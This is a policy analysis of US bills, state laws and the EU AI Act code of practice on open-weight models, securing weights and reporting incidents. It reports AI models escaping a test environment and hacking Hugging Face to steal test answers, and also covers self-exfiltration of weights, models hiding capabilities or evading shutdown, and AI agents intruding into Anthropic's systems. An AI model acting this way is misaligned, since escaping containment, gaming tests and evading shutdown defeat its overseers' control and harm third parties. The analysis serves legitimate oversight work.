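Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. A discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the federal bills, mainly because it is the first to deal directly with the pace of AI development. Under the bill, government evaluators would also work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment.

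As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the SAFE draft would require models to undergo tests and meet the government's safety standards, and would let the Secretary of Commerce block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The MONITOR Act would instead make a developer wait for approval in every case. The practical difference may be small for an open-weight developer, since it could not publish the weights before the evaluators had finished.

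The SAFE draft would also require the tests before a developer's own staff could use the model, so a developer could not avoid them by keeping the weights to itself. A secrecy rule would allow a dangerous model as long as it never left the company's servers.

CAISI could also regulate how fast companies develop models. It could require them to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or to limit the resources they put into development. It could require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", and Hashim and colleagues think this would let it ban fully automated AI research. Limits like these could prevent a company from producing a set of weights.

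Most of the draft's rules would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it. The Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt models almost as soon as it passed, but until the other rules applied, officials could stop an open release only if they learned of the danger beforehand.

### Whether SAFE would end open-weight models

The SAFE draft provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe would regulate frontier models according to how dangerous they are, and a developer whose model met the standards could still publish its weights. Most open-weight releases are smaller models, which a law limited to frontier AI would not cover. Jacob Robinson, a critic of the draft, has charged that it would end open-weight models, but these provisions do not go that far.

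The charge is more plausible for future open-weight models at the frontier. The government would write the safety standards after the law passed, and could write standards that few open releases would meet. If a standard required developers to monitor users or be able to withdraw a model after release, no open-weight developer could comply. Many could comply if the standard tested only whether a model could help somebody cause a catastrophe. A future administration could also tighten the standards without a new law from Congress.

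Liability might also discourage open release. The draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This clearly applies when a hosted model breaks into a stranger's server while carrying out an ordinary task. It applies less clearly when a criminal retrains a downloaded copy and orders it to attack a hospital, because the criminal intended the attack.

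The difficult cases lie between these two. Suppose a small company fine-tunes an open-weight model to manage its accounts, and the altered model hacks a supplier without anyone intending it. The original developer could argue that the fine-tuning caused the problem, or that the altered copy is no longer its model. The supplier could answer that the dangerous ability came from the original weights. SB 1047 would have set a threshold based on how much the other company spent on fine-tuning. Without a threshold of some kind, an open-weight developer could face claims over copies it has never seen, while the developer of a hosted model could at least check its own records and intervene.

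The sponsors' joint statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), presents the bill as more limited than Robinson's charge suggests. It describes "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". It does not discuss open-weight models, so it does not answer Robinson directly. Maloy said companies should be able to show that they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

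Those assurances address concerns about the emergency power better than concerns about the ordinary standards, which would apply even without immediate danger. The sponsors could remove much of the doubt by stating that a standard may not require control over copies after release, or by judging open-weight models by the catastrophic harm they could cause. They might decline because they want the power to stop a dangerous open release, but then they would have to accept that Robinson is right about some models.

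The draft would also leave states free to adopt stricter rules. The sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three main bills, including the latest version of the FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws. A developer could therefore meet the federal standards and still face a state ban on publishing the same weights.

### Anthropic's draft: a judge decides

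Anthropic's draft bill would give the government a much weaker power to block models. Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October 2026, and no member of Congress had introduced the bill by then. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), which summarised Politico's report, the government could block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from the model developing a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping its developer's control.

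The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for the order and make a detailed case, separate from anything an independent evaluator had found (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.

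This procedure would especially favour open-weight developers. The department would have to learn about a planned publication, prepare its case and obtain an order before the weights went online, because an order would achieve little after that. A judge would probably also treat the loss of a useful open-weight model as a harm to users and the public, which would count against an order.

Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, according to Hashim. It would therefore probably invalidate a state rule like the one in New York's June 2025 bill, which prohibited unreasonably risky releases. The July version of the FRONTIER Act does not clearly block such a rule. Anthropic's draft would thus give officials less power to stop a publication than the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act or the SAFE draft.

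Anthropic has never released an open-weight model. In July 2026, technology companies signed an open letter organised by Nvidia against limits on such models. OpenAI and Google signed days later, but Anthropic did not. Masnick (2026) reported that Anthropic said it opposed a ban, though he argued that the restrictions it favoured would take away what makes open-weight models useful. Anthropic's draft probably reflects the company's own experience more than any view about open weights. Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought Anthropic mainly feared that the government would enforce rules against the company.

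Hashim praised the draft's security provisions for AI companies as an improvement on the FRONTIER Act. Better security would help protect unreleased weights whether or not the government got the power to block models. He was much more critical of letting independent evaluators certify themselves and of never letting the Commerce Department set safety standards.

An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as containing "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Within days, the company promised changes, Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other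 criticisms.

### Shutdown orders and a duty of care

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, concentrated on stopping models that are already running. They unveiled their AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. It has not become law. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a model, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) lists several possible triggers:

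- a model hiding its capabilities or evading a shutdown order
- conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- a loss of control over the model

The bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue, and generally to models that took at least $100 million worth of computing power to develop. Violations could cost up to $20 million a day.

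Politico's account does not mention weights, but the Lieu–Moran bill would require companies to build the technical capacity to shut down, throttle or suspend their systems. A similar duty in SB 1047 provoked the strongest opposition to that bill, and California's legislators eventually limited it to models "controlled by a developer". With a similar limit, the Lieu–Moran bill would not prevent publication, because a company would only have to be able to stop the copies it ran itself. Without that limit, a large company that published the weights of a covered model could not be sure of complying, and a fine of $20 million a day would probably deter it from publishing.

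Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft in September 2026. It would have let the government block unsafe models, imposed a duty of care on AI companies, and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which cited Reuters. A duty of care could affect open-weight developers even if officials never blocked a model. As with SB 1047, the effect would depend largely on whether the duty covered harm from copies that other people had modified.

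### Handing weights to the government

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This is almost the opposite of a secrecy rule. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025, and it has not become law.

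Developers would have to give the department the materials it needed for the tests on request. The bill lists the model's weights, code and training data among the materials the department may request. The department would not have to request the weights in every case, but a developer could not refuse to provide them on grounds of secrecy. A developer that refused could not lawfully deploy the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

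The ban on deployment depends on whether a developer takes part in the programme, not on whether its model passes. The bill would compel disclosure to the government, but a developer that cooperated could apparently still publish the weights after a worrying result.

A requirement to show weights to officials would burden closed developers much more than open ones. A company that plans to publish its weights soon loses little by showing them to officials first. For a company that sells access to a hosted model, the weights may be its most valuable trade secret, and every additional copy increases the risk of theft.

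Officials have reasons to want direct access to a model's weights. With it, they could fine-tune the model to see whether its safeguards hold, or look for hidden abilities that ordinary tests miss. The evaluators whom the SAFE draft would place inside companies could do this work on the developer's own machines, if the final law gave them sufficient access. The developer would lose some secrecy towards the government, but the government wouldn't need its own copy of the weights.

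## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect those models against theft, but it does not forbid publishing the weights. It also reduces the paperwork for developers that publish the weights of less capable models. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out detailed security measures, which no longer apply to a model once its weights are public. But developers that sign the code also promise not to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, and this could keep some weights private. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026.

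### The cybersecurity duty

The Act's rules apply to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. Offering the weights for download counts as placing the model on the market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Developers have heavier duties if their model has "systemic risk", which broadly means that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual US threshold. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate models trained with fewer operations as having systemic risk.

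For these models, Article 55 requires developers to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. This duty does not mention weights, but the European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, names "securing model weights" as one way to provide the protection. It also lists dangers developers should consider, including "accidental model leakage, unauthorised releases" and theft. A developer's deliberate release of its own model is not unauthorised, so the recital does not support a ban on publication.

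### Where the open-source exemptions stop

Developers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the model. The Act waives both duties for models that have a free and open-source licence and public parameters, "including the weights", as the European Commission's *Article 53* shows. Developers of these open models also don't have to appoint a representative in the EU if they are based outside it. All developers of open models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

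Only some open-weight models qualify. The licence must allow "access, usage, modification, and distribution", so a model whose licence prohibits certain uses may not qualify. The Commission also requires the developer to provide the model free of charge.

The exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk. Meta trained Llama 3.1 with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is well above the EU threshold but below the US one. Meta would therefore have all the duties unless it rebutted the presumption of systemic risk. Because it released the model before August 2025, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

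People who adapt such a model usually don't have these duties. Under the Commission's interpretation, they become providers only if their fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute, or about 1.3 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1.

The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter worried that the threshold would soon cover too many models. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have the heavier duties, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, consider capabilities as well as computing power, or speed up rebuttals. The Commission's choice would also determine how many open-weight models keep the exemptions.

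### The attackers a developer must withstand

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the code's Safety and Security chapter as the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to choose a "Security Goal" specifying which attackers their defences must stop, including two kinds that every signatory must cover.

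The first threat is a capable criminal group or similar outsider. The code describes a team roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals that spends several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The team already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. The second threat is an insider, which can be an employee, a spy hired by the company, or an AI model that tries to copy its own weights. The definition also includes accidental leaks.

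The compulsory list does not include hostile governments, but developers must also plan for "other expected threat actors", taking into account their models' current and likely future capabilities. The developer of a model with strong hacking abilities would find it hard to argue that no government would want to steal the weights.

The code then lists measures for protecting "unreleased model parameters", a term that includes weights. Developers must:

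- keep a secure register of every device and location that stores a copy
- set alerts for copying to devices the company does not manage
- encrypt stored and transported weights to at least 256-bit security, where appropriate
- decrypt weights only for legitimate use, in memory that does not keep data when the power goes off
- approve each person and program that needs access, and review the approvals at least every six months
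- run background checks on staff who could read or change the weights
- isolate models in restricted environments so that they cannot copy themselves out

A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and it can introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. It also has to test its defences, for example by hiring people to attack them. California, New York and Illinois set no comparable minimum.

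These obligations apply to a model "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". This explicitly allows the developer to publish the parameters, whereas the US state laws imply this through the word "unreleased". The obligations end separately for each model, so a company that publishes one model must keep protecting its others.

### Models weaker than the best open-weight model

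The code also excuses a developer from securing a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one open-weight model. Read literally, this exemption does not cover an equally capable model. The exemption in the US export rule of January 2025 was slightly broader because it also covered models that only matched the best open-weight model.

The code does not explain this exemption, but the reasoning is probably the same as in the export rule: thieves have little use for a model weaker than one that is freely available, so guarding it would barely reduce the risk to the public. The company may still want to protect its trade secrets, but it can decide how much to spend on that.

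This reasoning is sound when one model is better than another at everything, but models often have uneven abilities. A closed model might be worse than the best open-weight model at mathematics but better at designing viruses, and the code doesn't specify which ability counts. Its commitments should be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to reduce systemic risk, so a developer would be unwise to rely on the exemption for such a model. The comparison is also between individual versions of models, so a developer might have to guard a more capable internal version even if its public one is exempt.

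The exemption removes only the code's security commitment, and the developer must still assess the model's other risks.

### Reporting a breach within five days

Signatories must report "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules. They must do so within five days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that their model was involved. The code defines exfiltration broadly, as "access or transfer" of weights or associated assets from secure storage, by either an unauthorised actor or the model itself. This could cover an intruder who opened the files without copying them, although the breach must be "serious".

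It is less clear whether a theft must cause harm to count as a "serious incident". The code's breach category does not mention harm, and the code has separate categories, with different deadlines, for deaths, injuries, damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. But the Act defines a serious incident by such consequences, and the code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. A developer could argue that a theft without such consequences is only a "near miss", the code's term for an event that could have become a serious incident.

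The code is probably best read as requiring developers to report the theft itself. Otherwise the category would add little, because many thefts would be reportable only after they led to one of the other harms. On that reading, the code resembles the federal FRONTIER Act more than California's SB 53, which requires a report only if the theft causes an injury.

Deliberately publishing weights is not exfiltration, but the same category of incident includes cyberattacks. If somebody used a downloaded model to carry out a serious cyberattack, the original developer might have to report it within five days of learning that its model was involved. Under the code, signatories should look for such cases in news and police reports, incident databases and similar sources.

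### What a developer must show before publishing

Before releasing a model, a signatory must identify the model's systemic risks, test it and decide whether those risks are acceptable. Outside evaluators must usually take part in the tests. The signatory must also write a report for the AI Office that gives "a detailed justification" for its decision and explains which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification.

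The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the office does not have to approve it. If the office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim report with the main justification. The Commission should know about the model before then, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold.

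The code restricts publication mainly through its rule that signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, signatories must take measures such as adding safeguards or withholding the model, then reassess the risks.

This rule could in effect forbid a company to publish a particular model's weights. Suppose tests show that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, and that a little fine-tuning removes its refusals. The company might consider the risk acceptable through an API, but it would struggle to justify offering the weights for download. The code requires safeguards to withstand pressure such as "fine-tuning attacks", taking into account how the company plans to distribute the model. One precaution it suggests is "not making the model parameters publicly available for download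 initially".

Companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but these must normally include measurable capability levels, a safety margin and a justification. The AI Office can read the criteria unredacted. The safety margin must allow for improvements made to a model after the assessment. This requirement is stricter for open-weight models because the developer cannot know what others will add to a downloaded copy.

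The rule also seems to apply when a company publishes the weights of a model it already hosts. Users would gain new ways to change and run the model, which probably counts as a material change in its "affordances". If so, the company would have to complete a new assessment before publishing. The FRONTIER Act is more explicit because it names the release of weights.

### The problem of copies beyond the developer's control

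Mozilla, the AI Alliance and others objected to SB 1047 mainly on the grounds that developers cannot control or answer for downloaded copies of a model. This objection is also relevant to the EU code, whose signatories must keep monitoring a model after release and may have to withdraw it if its risks become unacceptable.

The final text partly addresses this objection. It does not require a company to log every use of a model, and its suggested monitoring methods include following public forums and software repositories, which an open-weight developer can do. Signatories must also give independent researchers free access to their models for safety testing, and publishing the weights is one accepted way to do this. The code has no general requirement that developers be able to shut down every copy of a model. Small and medium-sized companies can provide less detail in their reports.

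The code also has a lighter procedure for a model that is no riskier than an earlier one that meets the code's conditions. For example, the company doesn't have to use outside evaluators. To compare the two models, it needs detailed knowledge of the earlier one, including its parameters, so a well-documented open-weight model could serve as the reference.

None of this solves the problem for a model that is safe to host but dangerous to publish. Its developer has to make the safeguards survive fine-tuning, remove the dangerous abilities, or keep the weights private. The drafters accepted that result for the most dangerous models, much as SB 1047's supporters had.

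### Who has signed, and how the Commission enforces the rules

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models, has also signed. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, the one that covers weights. DeepSeek is not on the list, and Meta had not signed by late July 2026, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

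Companies that don't sign the code must still follow the Act. They have to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", so a developer such as Meta could protect its unreleased weights differently but would still have to meet the cybersecurity duty. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that non-signatories can expect more requests for information and must provide more detail.

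If a company breaks the rules, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission can also demand documents and access to a model for testing. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. It could therefore stop a company from publishing a particular model's weights. As with the emergency orders in the US drafts, a recall would do little about copies already downloaded.

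The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, officials had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred and how they had changed their security in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, removals from the market and fines where necessary. The signatories objected that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare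 about themselves, and wanted officials to have the power to check those claims.

That would take more staff. Soares reports that the AI Office's safety team had 38 people in July. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face that month, it was also unclear whether the Commission could act, because the Act generally exempts testing before release, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The same doubt might arise if a model copied its own weights out of a laboratory during a test, although OpenAI and the other signatories have promised to secure their models throughout development.

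## Which events involving weights must be reported

No state law, federal draft or EU rule clearly requires a developer that deliberately publishes a model's weights to report it as an incident. They differ mainly over theft. If someone stole weights but caused no known harm, the federal FRONTIER Act would require the developer to tell the government within 72 hours, and the EU's code of practice probably allows five days. The laws of California, New York and Illinois generally require a report only if the theft leads to death or injury.

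*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an Institute for Law & AI commentary, points out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. California's law is already in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act is a pending bill, and the EU code applies only to companies that sign it. The table applies the definitions to six events. Its entries are interpretations of the wording, not rulings by a court or regulator.

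| Event | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer deliberately publishes the weights | No report | No report, unless "loss of control" has a very broad meaning | No report |
| A thief copies the weights, with no known harm | No report unless death or injury follows | Report within 72 hours | Probably report within 5 days |
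| An employee leaks the weights | No report unless death or injury follows | Report within 72 hours if deliberate, and probably if accidental | Probably report within 5 days, though an accident is less clear |
| A model copies its own weights out | Report if death or injury follows, or if the model's deception of its developer shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Report within 72 hours | Report within 5 days |
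| Somebody carries out an attack with a downloaded and altered copy | Report if it causes a catastrophe of a listed kind; possibly also if the alteration broke the licence and somebody was hurt | Report if it causes a catastrophe of a listed kind; possibly also if the alteration broke the licence | Probably report a serious cyberattack within 5 days |
| An intruder never reaches the weights | No report | No report | Probably no report, unless the developer's own model caused a serious breach |

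### Leaks and models that copy themselves

An employee who sells a company's weights commits exfiltration under the FRONTIER Act, even if they had permission to open the files, because they had no permission to take them away. The Act less clearly covers accidental uploads, because it does not mention "inadvertent release", which California's vetoed SB 1047 and New York's June 2025 bill both listed. But an employee who accidentally puts the files on a public server still had no permission to do so, and strangers who download them get access that the company never meant to give. The company would probably have to report this, though if it removed the files before anybody opened them, it could argue that no incident had occurred.

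The EU code's definition of exfiltration has a similar gap. In the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, it covers only weights that the model itself or "an unauthorised actor" gets from secure storage. An employee with clearance is arguably an authorised actor, and a stranger who downloads the files from a public server does not take them from secure storage. A serious leak that does not count as exfiltration could still be reportable, because exfiltration is only one example of a "serious cybersecurity breach" and, under the glossary, "including" introduces a non-exhaustive list.

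The code's deadlines apply when "the involvement of their model (directly or indirectly) led to" the incident. Read strictly, this might exclude thefts by human hackers, because the stolen model does nothing to cause the theft. But then it would make little sense for the definition to mention an unauthorised actor, so being the target probably counts as involvement. *GPAI Model Obligations in Force and Final GPAI Code of Practice*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves open.

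A model that copies its own weights out is the easiest case under the EU code, which names "(self-)exfiltration" explicitly. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to report the event as exfiltration, loss of control, or both. Under the state laws, if nobody is hurt, the developer has to report it only when the model used "deceptive techniques" against the developer and the event shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Disguising the transfer as a routine backup might count as deceptive, but using a connection somebody had left open might not.

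### Attacks with a downloaded copy

When somebody downloads an open-weight model, alters it and uses it in an attack, the duty to report under the US texts depends mainly on whether the result was a catastrophe of a listed kind. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists three kinds: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, serious crimes and cyberattacks by a model with no meaningful human oversight, and a model evading control. If a hacker directed an altered model step by step and caused $2 billion in damage, the attack would apparently fit none of these. The FRONTIER Act also lists help with a "cyber weapon", so it could make the same attack reportable if the model gave assistance that was not publicly available.

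The developer's conduct must also have contributed materially to the harm. Publishing the weights is a form of deployment, so it could satisfy this condition. It is unclear whether a copy that someone else has altered still counts as one of the developer's models.

The EU code is broader because it covers any serious cyberattack to which the developer's model contributed, even indirectly. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment. They must also make it easier for users, and for companies that modify their models, to report incidents. An open-weight developer can do this by publishing a contact address with the download, but it will still depend on people it doesn't know to report incidents.

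### Does breaking a licence make a modification "unauthorized"?

People who download published weights have the developer's permission, but alterations are harder to classify. The US definitions cover "unauthorized" modification of a frontier model's weights, which could include fine-tuning away a model's safeguards when its licence forbids removing them.

The drafting gives this reading some support, because legislators excluded published weights from the cybersecurity provisions but not from the definitions of an incident. The cybersecurity provisions cover only "unreleased" weights in the state laws and "nonpublic" weights in the FRONTIER Act.

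They may instead have been thinking of an intruder who replaces the files on a developer's download page with a tampered version, so that everyone who downloads the model afterwards gets altered weights. That is an unauthorised modification of published weights, and the authorities would want to know about it. The words "access", "modification" and "exfiltration" also fit acts on the developer's own copy better than changes a user makes to a download, which don't affect the developer's files.

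The broad reading would also have the odd result that developers could reduce their reporting by removing safety terms from their licences. A developer that tried to forbid dangerous changes would have to report every breach it learned of, but if its licence allowed every modification, it would never have an unlicensed alteration to report.

The narrower reading, which leaves out licence breaches, therefore seems better, but the choice matters more under the federal bill than under the state laws. On the broad reading, the state laws would require a developer to report an unlicensed alteration only if it led to death or injury, though an attack that injured one person could count as an incident despite falling far short of a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act requires no harm, so on the same reading a developer that found a hundred unlicensed versions of its model online might have to report them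 all. The House text directs the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to define a "substantial modification" by regulation, but doesn't require a definition of an unauthorised modification. Congress could settle the question by limiting the item to copies in the developer's possession or on its official download pages.

This problem does not arise under the EU code's definition of exfiltration, which covers access and transfer but not modification.

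### Could "loss of control" cover every published model?

The FRONTIER Act also lists "Loss of control of such model" as an incident, without defining the phrase or requiring that anybody be hurt. Opponents of SB 1047 argued that a developer no longer controls a model once people have downloaded it. If so, publishing weights could count as a loss of control, and the developer of every open-weight frontier model would have to file an incident report within 72 hours of release.

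The rest of the bill suggests that a planned release of weights is not a reportable incident, although the words could be read to include one. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model "evading control of such developer or a user of such model", which describes something the model does. A downloaded model that follows its user's instructions has not evaded anyone's control. The bill also has a separate transparency report for releases of weights, so an emergency report about the same planned event would be strange. The reporting period starts when the developer learns facts suggesting that an incident has occurred, which is an unnatural way to describe a company's own launch.

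"Loss of control" more plausibly covers a model that breaks out of a test environment or keeps operating after its developer tries to stop it. An open-weight model could also escape its user's control, but the original developer often wouldn't find out.

The same question arises under the state laws, but in fewer cases, because they cover a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. On the broad reading, a developer might have to report a single death caused with a downloaded copy of its model. California may soon have to address this, since Governor Newsom asked officials in a September order to study adding more loss-of-control incidents to the law. If legislators removed the injury condition without defining "loss of control", the state law would have the same uncertainty as the federal bill.

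Even the broadest reading would not prohibit publication. The developer would have to report an already public release to the government, which would be a nuisance but not a reason to keep the weights secret.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released. Nobody had instructed them to do this, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. The accounts do not describe any theft of weights.

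Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI was arguably not required to report the breach under the state definition. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm of a sort that did not occur here. The fourth concerns a model that deceives its developer, and Arnold and Llerena divided it into three conditions:

- The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The models did bypass restrictions and try to pass a test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and the public accounts did not show whether they tried to hide what they were doing.
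- The behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This condition was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company.
- The event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest condition to satisfy, since the attack injured nobody, caused limited financial harm and was a long way from mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

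A regulator could dispute the last point. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models evading their developer's control, and the July breach involved both, though on a smaller scale than the definition requires. OpenAI could answer that almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes a large attack more likely, so the regulator's argument would make the condition nearly meaningless. The text does not settle which reading is correct.

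The FRONTIER Act would more clearly require a report, because it doesn't require an injury, and models that leave their test environment and attack another company have very probably escaped their developer's control. According to the Center for AI Safety, the models were outside their test environment for several days before OpenAI realised. The 72-hour reporting period would have started only once OpenAI had enough information to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred.

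Under the EU code, the breach looks like a serious cyberattack by a signatory's own models, which the signatory must report within five days. The remaining doubt is whether the Act covers tests of unreleased models. OpenAI had recently released GPT-5.6 Sol, so there is less doubt about that model.

Even if California's law did apply, the state would learn little. A report must contain the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena wrote that officials would still need to know, among other things, how hard it was to escape the test environment, how OpenAI discovered the breach, and how long it took to respond.

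The EU code requires considerably more. The first report must describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's role and the company's response. The company must update it at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and deliver a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a company may send an incomplete first report if it records what is missing. This makes a five-day deadline more realistic, because a company rarely understands a breach fully in the first week.

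### The intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through sales, human resources and IT software supplied by other companies. Cathedral's draft report described access to salary information, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered some systems but said they never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations.

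The companies dispute how serious this was. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the Washington Post that Cathedral reached only a "limited set" of systems, and that Anthropic shut off the access the same day. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to outside suppliers. If so, Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* points out, the 12 hours would cover only the successful part of the work.

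According to Anthropic, nobody accessed the weights and nobody was hurt, so the state laws require no report. The FRONTIER Act would not require one either. Its first item covers any unauthorised access to weights, however brief, but not access to the company's other systems. Messages that discuss a model are not its weights, even if they contain valuable secrets.

The EU code's definition of exfiltration also covers a model's "associated assets", a term the code does not explain. It might include training code or the tools needed to run a model, but salary records clearly fall outside it, and ordinary staff messages probably do too. The intrusion could still be reportable if the breach was serious and one of Anthropic's own models had powered Cathedral's agents, because the model would then have helped cause the breach. Otherwise the intrusion was at most a near miss. The code does not require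 a separate report for each near miss, but a report on a later serious incident must mention any related pattern of near misses.

Cathedral said it had acted under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, which lets outside researchers test the company's systems and report flaws. If the agents had reached the weights, that would have been a reportable incident under the FRONTIER Act only if the programme's terms did not authorise the access. Unauthorised access would be reportable even if the researchers meant no harm and copied nothing. Anthropic complained that Cathedral had not disclosed all of its testing, so the two might have disagreed about whether the work stayed within the terms.

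Officials can still learn something about the safety of weights from an intrusion like this. Tangermann quotes an unnamed Trump administration official who worried that if a new startup could get in, "the Chinese aren't far behind". Arnold and Llerena would make companies report unexpected information that "demonstrates safety and security failures", which could cover this case. But a duty to report every intrusion into an AI company's business software would mostly produce reports about payroll and sales records. A sensible version might cover intrusions that give someone a realistic route to the weights, such as the theft of login details for the systems that store them.

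### Reporting theft before anyone is hurt

Reporting a theft immediately gives the authorities time to find the thief or warn likely targets, and it can let other developers check whether the same method would work against them. Arnold and Llerena add that if a company must report only after grave harm, the government will often already know about the event. They would require reports of model theft "even in the absence of harm".

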